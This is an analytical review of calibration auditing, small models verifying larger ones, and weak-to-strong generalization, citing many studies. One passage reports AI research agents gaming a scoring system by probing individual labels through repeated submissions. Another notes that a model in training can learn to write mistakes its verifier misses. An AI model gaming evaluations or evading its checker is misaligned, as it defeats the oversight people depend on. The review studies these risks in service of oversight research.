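The best evidence that ordinary training leaves errors behind comes from *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which describes a correction algorithm that Meta has applied to hundreds of models in production. The algorithm fits boosted decision trees to the outcomes, starting from the existing predictions and using them as an extra input feature. A tree can therefore isolate a group such as "young users with a prediction above 0.8" without anybody defining it beforehand. Each round's predictions become the extra feature for the next, and the process stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, the original model stays unchanged.

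Several rounds are often necessary because changing the predictions changes which cases have a prediction above 0.8. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of 11 public datasets tested.

In live experiments on one of Meta's platforms, the corrected version significantly outperformed the existing model in 24 of 27 cases. The existing models already used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores to correct overall miscalibration. On a second platform, the correction lowered the logarithmic loss of 88.7% of 120 models, though the median improvement was only 1.39%. In a later round, it helped 80.3% of 65 models, with a median improvement of 0.86%.

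Many of the models on the second platform may have been miscalibrated overall, since the median calibration error fell by more than half. The first platform gives better evidence of failures that depend on the input. There the correction also improved how well the models ranked positive cases above negative ones, again for 24 of the 27. Rescaling alone can't improve a ranking, so the gain must have come from the other features. The original models were also boosted trees, so the correction found errors that the same kind of model had missed.

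Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that correcting for groups can reduce accuracy. On the public datasets, with logistic regression as the original model, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression. MCGrad also lowered the log loss by 10.4%.

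However, the two studies measured different things. Hansen and colleagues reported the size of the worst group's error, whereas Tax and colleagues reported the strength of the evidence for it, in standard errors. If predictions are near 0.5, an error of 0.01 is about one standard error in a group of 3,000 cases and 11 in a group of 300,000. Some datasets in the later study had over three million cases, so an error that Hansen and colleagues would have considered negligible could dominate the result.

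The two teams' choice of groups also explains some of the gap. Tax and colleagues generated a large collection of groups by combining features, whereas Hansen and colleagues used a small set. On the small set, MCGrad's average reduction was still 54%, but it beat every alternative on only 5 of the 11 datasets, compared with 10 on the large collection.

The improvement in logarithmic loss on public data is also weak evidence about weak auditors. On the larger census income dataset, the auditor was more powerful than the predictor, which was a logistic regression model. MCGrad ran for 35 rounds, and by default each round can add up to 94 trees. Adding some 3,000 trees to a logistic regression model produces a different and much stronger model.

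### Making the audit part of training

MCGrad came with only a partial theoretical guarantee. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a similar procedure that minimizes squared loss. In each round, the algorithm looks for an update that takes the input and the current prediction and returns a better prediction. It stops when no update in a chosen class lowers the loss by more than a small amount.

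The final predictor's guarantees depend on which updates the class contains. Let b be a test function of the input. If the updates can add any multiple of b to all the predictions, b has almost no correlation with the final predictor's errors. If the updates can also be limited to cases whose current prediction lies in a given interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated with respect to b once its predictions have been rounded into intervals. Without the rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large, because an unrounded predictor may give almost every case a slightly different value.

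Globus-Harris and Livni Navon criticise the loss-minimization theorem for not being constructive, since a developer can't use it to work out which auditors a particular network is safe from. The version with a penalty on nodes partly addresses this, because the developer chooses k in advance, but it still requires the best network of any size. Their own algorithm only has to reach a point where no single update helps much, rather than the lowest possible loss, and a developer can check this with ordinary regression on held-out data.

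A class of updates that can express more corrections protects against more auditors, but it needs more data because it can also fit more chance patterns. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon don't claim that their method generally needs less data than earlier algorithms. It avoids rounding the predictions in every iteration, but the class of updates has to be expressive enough to make up for the lack of rounding.

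### When the population changes

All these guarantees hold for the population that supplied the training data. Suppose a hospital where 80% of patients are in group A starts using the two-group predictor, which gives everyone 0.7. The event now happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases, so the predictor, which was calibrated overall, is off by 0.12. A predictor that gave 0.9 to A and 0.5 to B would still be calibrated.

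Let w(x) be how many times more common the input x is in the new population than in the old one. If the true rate for each input stays the same, then for any test c

E_new[c (y − p)] = E_old[w c (y − p)]

Auditing the new population with the test c therefore gives the same result as auditing the old population with the test wc. In the example, w is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and with c = 1 the right-hand side is 0.12. If the predictor already passes tests of the form wc, it stays multicalibrated in the new population. Ye and Li prove more general results, in which the protection depends on how well the class of tests can represent w.

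No such guarantee is possible if the true rates change, for example because a new treatment makes a disease less deadly. Tax and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to old data can then make predictions worse. They examined some of the models that MCGrad had harmed and traced most of the damage to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations. An auditor with recent labelled cases from where a model is in use can find errors of this kind, however well the model was trained on the old data.

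## Can smaller language models tell when larger ones are wrong?

The audits so far were of predictors that output a probability for a yes/no event. A language model outputs text, but whether its answer to a question is correct is also a yes/no event, so the theorem can be applied.

Let y be 1 if the large model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the large model's own probability that the answer is correct. Under right-or-wrong scoring the loss is 1 − y, so the large model's estimate of its loss is 1 − p. A smaller model that gives the answer a probability f of being correct forecasts a loss of 1 − f. Its advantage is

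E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − f)²]

which is the difference between the squared errors of two forecasts of correctness. By the theorem, a smaller model that forecasts correctness with a lower squared error has shown that p is not multicalibrated with respect to any class of tests that contains f − p. Right-or-wrong scoring has no blind spot.

The result applies only to the p the auditor used, and there are several ways to get p from a language model. One is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer as it wrote them. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next word when it is shown its answer and asked whether it is correct. A third is the number the model writes when asked how confident it is.

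### What a better ranking shows

Most studies of language models report a ranking metric instead of the squared error. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A smaller model can have a higher AUROC without having an advantage. Suppose a large model answers equal numbers of questions of types A and B. It is right on 90% of A and 50% of B, but its p is always 0.7. A smaller model gives 0.2 to every answer in A and 0.1 to every answer in B. The smaller model's AUROC is 0.74, against 0.5 for the large model, but its squared error is 0.495, against 0.21. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't affected by the smaller model's numbers being far too low. An advantage can also exist without any difference in AUROC, as with the earlier classifier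 that was overconfident but ranked its cases perfectly.

A higher AUROC is still evidence that p could be improved. If p were the best forecast anyone could make from the two models' scores together, no ranking based on those scores could beat it. Whenever the smaller model ranks two answers correctly and the large model doesn't, p must be off for at least one of them. Averaging over all pairs gives

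average size of p's error ≥ r(1 − r) × (difference in AUROC)

where r is the share of answers that are correct, and p's error is its distance from the share correct among answers with the same two scores. In the example the right side is 0.21 × 0.24 = 0.05, and the actual average error is 0.2.

Turning a better ranking into a better forecast requires fitting the smaller model's scores to labelled outcomes. In the example, this would replace 0.2 and 0.1 with 0.9 and 0.5, for an advantage of 0.04. Without this step, a higher AUROC does not show whether the smaller model's own forecasts, or any test in a limited class, could expose the failure.

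### Before the answer and after it

A smaller model can try to predict from the question alone whether the large model will answer correctly, or it can judge the finished answer. Researchers usually call the first kind of auditor an assessor and the second a verifier. An assessor has less information than the large model, whose p usually takes the answer into account, but it can make running the large model unnecessary. A verifier can look for contradictions in the answer or solve the problem itself, so how well it works depends partly on its own ability at the task.

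The early experiments fell just short of being audits. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to predict whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, would correctly reformat items such as dates and email addresses. The forest used only simple features of the model and the prompt, such as whether an entry started with a digit. Its squared error was 0.125, worse than the 0.096 for GPT-3's own confidence. The forest's predictions were good enough to avoid some wasted queries, but they gave no evidence that GPT-3 was poorly calibrated.

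Because GPT-4's users could see its answers but not its internal probabilities, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave the same questions to Llama 2, a weaker open-weight model from Meta, and used Llama 2's confidence in its own answers as a substitute. Averaged across all levels of abstention, the accuracy of the GPT-4 answers they kept was 80.5% when they chose them by GPT-4's written confidence and 82.1% when they used Llama 2's confidence instead. GPT-4's written confidence was easy to beat because it was 0.9 on half of the questions. Adding a tiny fraction of Llama 2's score to it, just enough to break ties, produced much of the improvement.

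In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on a small model's internal activations to predict where a larger model would be confident about the next word. The classifiers reached an AUROC above 0.9 on a version of the task that left out borderline cases. Since a model can be confident and wrong, this doesn't show that the small model could find the larger one's mistakes.

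### Learning from a record of past answers

The most favourable evidence for small auditors comes from Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They collected paragraph-length answers to MMLU questions from eight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and a judge model with access to the correct answers marked each response right or wrong. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, on the marked answers from all eight models together. Given a question, the name of the model that had answered it and the full answer, Qwen3-8B learned to output "yes" if the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" was its forecast that the answer was correct.

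The table shows how well several models predicted whether Llama3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, would correctly answer each of about 3,500 new questions. Accuracy is the share of predictions that were right, counting a probability above 0.5 as a prediction that Llama3-70B would answer correctly. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of questions Llama3-70B answered correctly, after grouping the predictions into bins by probability.

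| Forecaster | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, without training (P(True)) | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B, trained on its own record | 80.7% | 0.029 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, trained on Llama3-70B's record | 84.4% | 0.029 | 0.875 |

The 8-billion-parameter model predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right better than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, by 2.4 points of accuracy and 0.265 of AUROC. The gain in accuracy is larger than it looks, because Llama3-70B was right about 78.3% of the time, so always predicting that it was right would already be about 78% accurate.

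These scores don't include the squared error, but they constrain it. A calibration error of 0.200 means that rescaling Llama3-70B's confidence would lower its squared error by at least 0.200² = 0.04, so an auditor that saw only p could have had an advantage. Part of the smaller model's success may come from this ordinary miscalibration, but not all of it, because a strictly increasing rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged. By the inequality above, with r(1 − r) = 0.17, any such rescaling would still be off by at least 0.17 × 0.265 = 0.045 on average, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the failure.

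The comparison with P(True) favours the auditor, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers while Llama3-70B was given none. The second row of the table is a fairer baseline. Training Llama3-70B on its own labelled answers raised its AUROC from 0.584 to 0.788, so most of the original gap came from a lack of labelled data. The smaller model still did better, but it was trained on eight times as many examples.

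It also improved less on the large model's own confidence when that confidence was better. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose record it had never seen. Its AUROC was 0.877, against 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's P(True), and the accuracies were almost identical at 87.1% and 87.0%. Most of the improvement was in calibration error, which fell from 0.074 to 0.029.

Size is also a poor measure of weakness here, because Qwen3-8B is a newer model than Llama3-70B. A test within the Gemma 3 family holds the generation fixed. Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of the questions correctly. Verifiers trained on its record judged its answers with an accuracy of 79.4% if they had 4 billion parameters, 81.2% with 12 billion and 82.5% with 27 billion. The smallest verifier thus did little better than accepting everything. (It could still have had an advantage in squared error, because a verifier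 can lower some probabilities from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing a single verdict.)

The auditor generalized better to new models than to new questions. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ranking was still as good as a TriviaQA-trained model's, but its calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. A user who wants warnings about a particular kind of question therefore still needs some labelled examples of that kind.

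### Does a model have special knowledge of its own answers?

If a large model's internal state contained information about its reliability that no outsider could get, a smaller model checking its answers would be at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues looked for such information by training two models of similar size to predict when they and each other would be correct. The table gives the AUROCs.

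| Forecaster | Model that answered | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen2.5-72B was better than the other model at predicting whether either model's answers were right. It also scores higher on MMLU, 83.5% against 78.3%, so it more often knows the right answer and can check other answers against it. If each model had special knowledge of itself, Qwen2.5-72B's lead should be larger on its own answers than on the other model's. Its lead was larger on its own answers when the models saw only the question (0.031 against 0.006), but smaller when they also saw the answer (0.054 against 0.087).

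The paper found the same thing in five smaller models without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of each model's answers, and its AUROC was lowest on its own answers.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In the paper's data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An outside model's internal state may contain a signal of whether that model would succeed, and on most questions the same signal also predicts whether the audited model will.

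One study tested whether a model's errors are easier to predict from its own activations than from another model's. It trained linear classifiers on the activations of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models read a question. On complete test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. The study then evaluated the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On three sets of factual questions, a model's own activations did better in every comparison. The gain was about 5% of the gap between a perfect AUROC and that of the best classifier using another model's activations. There was no gain on two sets of mathematics problems.

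An edge of 5% is small in absolute terms. When the researchers added a fourth model to the comparison, the significant AUROC gains on factual questions, averaged over layers, were between 0.015 and 0.034. The largest was for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, where the best outside classifier scored only about 0.50, so the classifier using Gemma's own activations scored about 0.53, barely better than guessing.

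The selection of questions may also account for part of the edge. When exactly one of two models is right, any sign in the outside model's activations that it will succeed is also a sign that the other will fail. But the classifier was trained on all the questions, where the same sign usually meant that both would succeed, so a signal that helped outside classifiers in training makes them do worse on the test. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems were selected in the same way and showed no edge. Ashuach and colleagues also found that the edge on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as it should if it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact from memory.

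Adding Qwen3-32B allowed a comparison between small and large models. On the complete sets of factual questions, the best classifier based on a smaller model's activations scored 0.006 to 0.014 higher than the one based on Qwen3-32B's own activations. So on these questions, lacking access to the larger model's internal layers did not lower a small auditor's score.

A model can be worse at catching errors in its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, it found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written the answer itself. A different model can therefore be a useful checker even if it is no better at the task.

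### How much does the question reveal?

Forecasting from the question alone is much harder than judging an answer. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with 12 assessors, which predict from the question whether a model will answer correctly, and tested all 492 combinations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each assessor used one of four ways of turning a question into numbers and one of three standard classifiers. Most of the assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

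The researchers also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but left the results out of the paper because these models were not competitive with the simple classifiers. This finding may still be compatible with that of Xiao and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.76 from the question alone. The two studies used different questions, and Xiao and colleagues trained models with at least 7 billion parameters. Together, the results suggest that a small language model isn't automatically a good assessor.

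PredictaBoard's baseline for calibrated forecasts is an assessor that always predicts the large model's average success rate. An assessor that can't beat this constant forecast has little chance against a good self-estimate from the large model. Even an assessor that beats the baseline might still predict errors less well than the large model's own confidence, a comparison PredictaBoard doesn't directly make.

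A better description of the question helps an assessor predict whether a model will succeed. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each question demands. Assessors that used these ratings predicted the success of 15 language models better than assessors based on general-purpose text features or fine-tuning, especially on new kinds of task. The ratings thus partly make up for a simple assessor's more limited computation.

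Language models probably get better at estimating the quality of their own answers as they grow. *RPRA* (2026) asked models to predict, before answering, what score a judge model would give their response. Large models predicted their scores well, particularly those trained to reason at length, while smaller ones were often overconfident or underconfident. An auditor that easily improves on the self-estimates of today's mid-sized models may therefore have less to correct in a larger model's.

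### Stronger models make less visible mistakes

A verifier's success also depends on the kind of mistake it has to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems and their answers to questions testing knowledge and reasoning. The verifiers weren't shown the correct answers or trained for the task. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model attempted the same problems, so the difference isn't due to stronger models failing only on harder problems.

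The researchers attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that oversight, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong. When another language model was asked to look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

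We can estimate what the drop costs an auditor. If a verifier accepts a share s of correct answers and rejects a share t of wrong ones, the covariance between its verdict and correctness is

r(1 − r)(s + t − 1)

Suppose a large model is right 80% of the time and always gives p = 0.8, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers. If the verifier also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, the covariance is 0.10, and converting the verdicts into probabilities gives an advantage of 0.070. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, the covariance is 0.019 and the advantage is 0.005. Its verdicts can still be used to prove that p is miscalibrated, but its rejections are much less useful because more than half of the answers it rejects are correct.

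A stronger verifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, discarding the solutions each one rejected. The difference between them shrank as the models generating the solutions got stronger. For the strongest generators, neither verifier raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points.

Hard problems cause the opposite mistake, where the verifier rejects a correct solution. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which goes wrong when the problem is too hard for them. In the hard group, 39.1% of these false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers in training, reports false rejection rates in this experiment of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest.

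These results conflict less with Xiao and colleagues' success than they appear to. Their auditor had learned from the large model's labelled record, or at least from the records of similar models, while the verifiers in *Variation in Verification* relied on their general ability. The theorem concerns the best forecast in a class, and a model that only answers a prompt may forecast much worse than it could learn to. *Variation in Verification* also did not compare its verifiers' judgments with the confidence of the model that wrote the solution, and that model may find the same mistakes just as hard to detect.

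Some direct evidence suggests that prompting understates what small models can do. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to reproduce a large model's ratings of mathematics and science answers from the internal activations of models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. The classifiers matched those ratings much more closely than the small models did when prompted. But because the classifiers were trained to match the large model's ratings, they may also have learned its mistakes.

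### Checking proofs by frontier models

Most of the questions above have a short answer that a program can check, but a mathematical proof can fail at any step, and often only an expert can tell. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and accepted 58% of them. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

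The table shows the results for five of the 29 verifiers. The first two columns are derived from averages that the paper reports. The last column is the average of the verifier's accuracy on fully correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 83.9% |
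| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 15% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 57.0% |

The weakest verifiers accepted almost everything. A verifier with no skill could get the same high score in the first column by accepting everything, so only the second column separates good verifiers from bad ones.

Parameter count explains little of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B has about 20 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B, yet it caught roughly four to six times as many wrong steps. It was trained to reason at length before answering, and its score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns, rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 short attempts gave no meaningful improvement. A small auditor can therefore partly make up for its size by reasoning longer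 about each case.

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking a solution is easier than writing one. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

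This is weak support for that conclusion. A checker that accepted every step would agree with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal even if it had no skill at checking. Scoring above that level shows that the models could find some of their own mistakes, but not that checking is easier than solving. Each model checked only its own work, so the comparison also doesn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one. The result for gpt-oss-20B is better evidence because a small model judged the work of much stronger ones.

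All three models that wrote the solutions date from 2025. If the trend in *Variation in Verification* continues, the same verifiers would catch a smaller share of newer models' mistakes, though newer small models may also be better verifiers. The detection rate could fall even for a single model if its developers reward it for answers that a verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, while a model in training keeps changing what it writes and can learn to produce mistakes its verifier misses. The review suggests that tests on fixed answers understate this problem, but nobody has measured it directly.

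## How does auditing relate to training a strong model on a weak model's labels?

A developer who rewards a model for answers that a verifier accepts is using the verifier as a teacher. The teacher makes mistakes, and a strong model that fitted its verdicts perfectly would be no more accurate than the teacher. In experiments, however, the strong model often becomes more accurate than its teacher, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. The leading theory of this effect uses almost the same algebra as the theory of auditing.

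### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

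The researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, which shows how well it could have done. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

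| Task | PGR after ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 0.2 even for very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the weakest teachers, and above 0.4 for some small gaps between teacher and student |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. For chess, they got better results by training a series of models of increasing size, each on the previous model's labels, but no method helped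 on every task.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which would be impossible if they had agreed only on the correct labels. Larger students had more capacity to copy the mistakes, but they copied fewer of them than smaller students did.

The gains are harder to explain if we know only each model's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. Its explanation is that the two models have learned different things. The study compared 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original language tasks, and later work cites it as evidence that the gain depends on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

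### A search by AI agents

In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Each agent received a different starting idea and little other instruction. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat response people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

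The agents' methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human result for code. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have had a test at that scale. (In a later experiment on correcting other alignment failures, Anthropic found methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search.)

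The search that produced the 0.97 also relied on correct labels, which are needed to calculate PGR. The agents never saw those labels directly, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some learned individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such tricks, but even a search without them chooses methods by their scores on correct labels. The result therefore shows that a very good training method exists for these two models and this dataset, but not that someone with only the teacher's labels could have identified it. The mathematics result is better evidence, although the researchers allowed the agents' methods to be retuned there.

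### The misfit inequality

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains the gain geometrically. Let t(x) be the teacher's forecast, s(x) the student's, and p*(x) the true rate. A model's error is the mean squared distance between its forecast and the true rate, which excludes loss due to chance. Training selects s from a class of functions to minimize its mean squared distance to t. This minimum distance is the misfit.

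The theorem makes two assumptions about the student's class. It must be convex, so that a weighted average of any two members is also a member, and it must contain the true rate. The class is convex if, for example, training changes only the last linear layer of a pretrained network. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

To prove this, write t − p* as (t − s) + (s − p*) and square it:

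teacher's error = misfit + student's error + 2E[(t − s)(s − p*)]

It remains to show that the last term isn't negative. Suppose we move the student a small fraction β of the way towards the true rate, to s + β(p* − s). Because the class is convex, the new function is also in it, so it can't be closer to the teacher than s is. The move changes the squared distance to the teacher by

−2βE[(t − s)(p* − s)] + β²E[(p* − s)²]

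This must be at least zero for every β between 0 and 1. For very small β the second term is negligible, so E[(t − s)(p* − s)] can't be positive. Reversing the sign of the second factor gives the required result.

Suppose two inputs, A and B, are equally likely and have true rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Pretraining has taught the student that A's rate is 0.4 higher than B's, but not what either rate is. The student's class therefore contains every pair of forecasts in which A's is 0.4 higher than B's. The teacher forecasts 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B.

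| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| Student | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |

The student matches the teacher's average of 0.75 and keeps its own difference of 0.4. The misfit is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the error falls by exactly that amount. The PGR in squared error is 0.9. The teacher's forecasts were 0.05 too high on average and understated the difference between A and B. The student keeps the error in the average but removes the error in the difference.

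In simulations, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also trained students to predict physical properties of molecules, using labels from much smaller networks. On one dataset, they ranked eight teachers by error minus misfit, and the top-ranked teacher had produced the best student. But all eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 larger than that difference, so the gain was smaller than the misfit. A second version of the theorem allows for such shortfalls by adding terms for a finite sample and for a student class that only approximately contains the truth. The rule has limited use for choosing teachers, because anyone with enough correct labels to measure the teachers' errors could measure the students' errors directly.

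### The same test in both theories

An auditor checks whether a strong predictor's errors correlate with the functions in a class. A student that has finished training has passed the same kind of test, with the teacher's labels in place of the true ones. The papers on the two subjects don't state this link as a theorem, but it follows from their proofs.

It is simplest for a linear class, one that contains every weighted sum of its members. Suppose the auditor's tests form such a class and see only the input. (This version of multicalibration, without access to the prediction, is multiaccuracy.) If the strong predictor p passes perfectly, then for every test g

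E[g(x)(p*(x) − p(x))] = 0

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) describes this geometrically: the predictor's error is at right angles to every combination of the tests. Now suppose that the student's class is linear and the student is as close to the teacher as the class allows. If some g in the class correlated with t − s, adding a small multiple of g to the student would bring it closer. So for every g in the student's class

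E[g(x)(t(x) − s(x))] = 0

| | Auditing | Training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | Strong predictor | Strong student |
| Target | True rate | Teacher's forecast |
| Residual | p* − p | t − s |
| Functions that test it | The weak auditor's class | The student's own class |
| Meaning of a large residual that passes | A large error the auditor can't find | A large part of the teacher's forecast that the student didn't copy |

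The misfit result follows directly from the second equation. Because no g in the class correlates with t − s, adding g to the student raises its mean squared distance from the teacher by exactly E[g²]. If the true rate is in the class, then p* − s is one possible g. Adding it turns the student into the true rate, whose distance from the teacher is the teacher's error. The teacher's error is therefore the misfit plus the student's error, with no inequality. (In the example, the permitted changes add the same amount to both forecasts, and these changes form a linear class.)

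The link also works without a linear or convex class, if the teacher acts as an auditor of its own student. Use the disagreement t − s as a test function. It lies between −1 and 1, and computing it takes one run of each model. Expanding the squares gives

teacher's error − student's error = misfit − 2E[(t − s)(y − s)]

where y is the true outcome. This is the formula for a loss predictor's advantage with the sign reversed, since the teacher is now trying to beat the student at forecasting the outcome. Two consequences follow:

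- If the student's multicalibration error is at most τ over some class that contains t − s, it beats its teacher by at least the misfit minus 2τ.
- If the student is worse than its teacher, t − s is a witness against it, with a correlation of more than half the misfit.

Neither statement assumes anything about the student's class, because a test on true outcomes replaces those assumptions. Charikar and colleagues show that the test is unnecessary if the student's class is convex and contains the truth, because the correlation then can't be positive.

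An auditor with true outcomes can also find errors the student inherited from the teacher. In the example, the student's forecasts are too high by 0.05 for both inputs, so even an auditor whose only test function returns 1 for everyone has a witness. With about 270 outcomes, the expected result is two standard errors from zero, and subtracting 0.05 from the forecasts makes the student exactly right. Auditing against the teacher's labels would not have revealed this error, because the student agrees with them on average. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the related point that a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated teacher inherits its calibration error.

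A student can be both more accurate than its teacher and easier to audit. If the teacher says 0.5 for both inputs and the student says 0.7 and 0.3, the error falls from 0.08 to 0.04. No loss predictor could have beaten the teacher's self-estimate, because 0.5 is the blind spot of squared loss. A loss predictor can beat the student's self-estimate by up to 0.4² × 0.2² = 0.0064, so an auditor that forecasts the loss can now detect the remaining error.

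A student trained on weak labels passes tests that depend on the input. Full multicalibration also requires it to pass tests that depend on its own prediction, which generally aren't in the student's class, so the comparison is limited. The theorem that minimizing loss yields multicalibration for large networks doesn't apply here, because it assumes training on true outcomes.

### The same misfit can mean a gain or a loss

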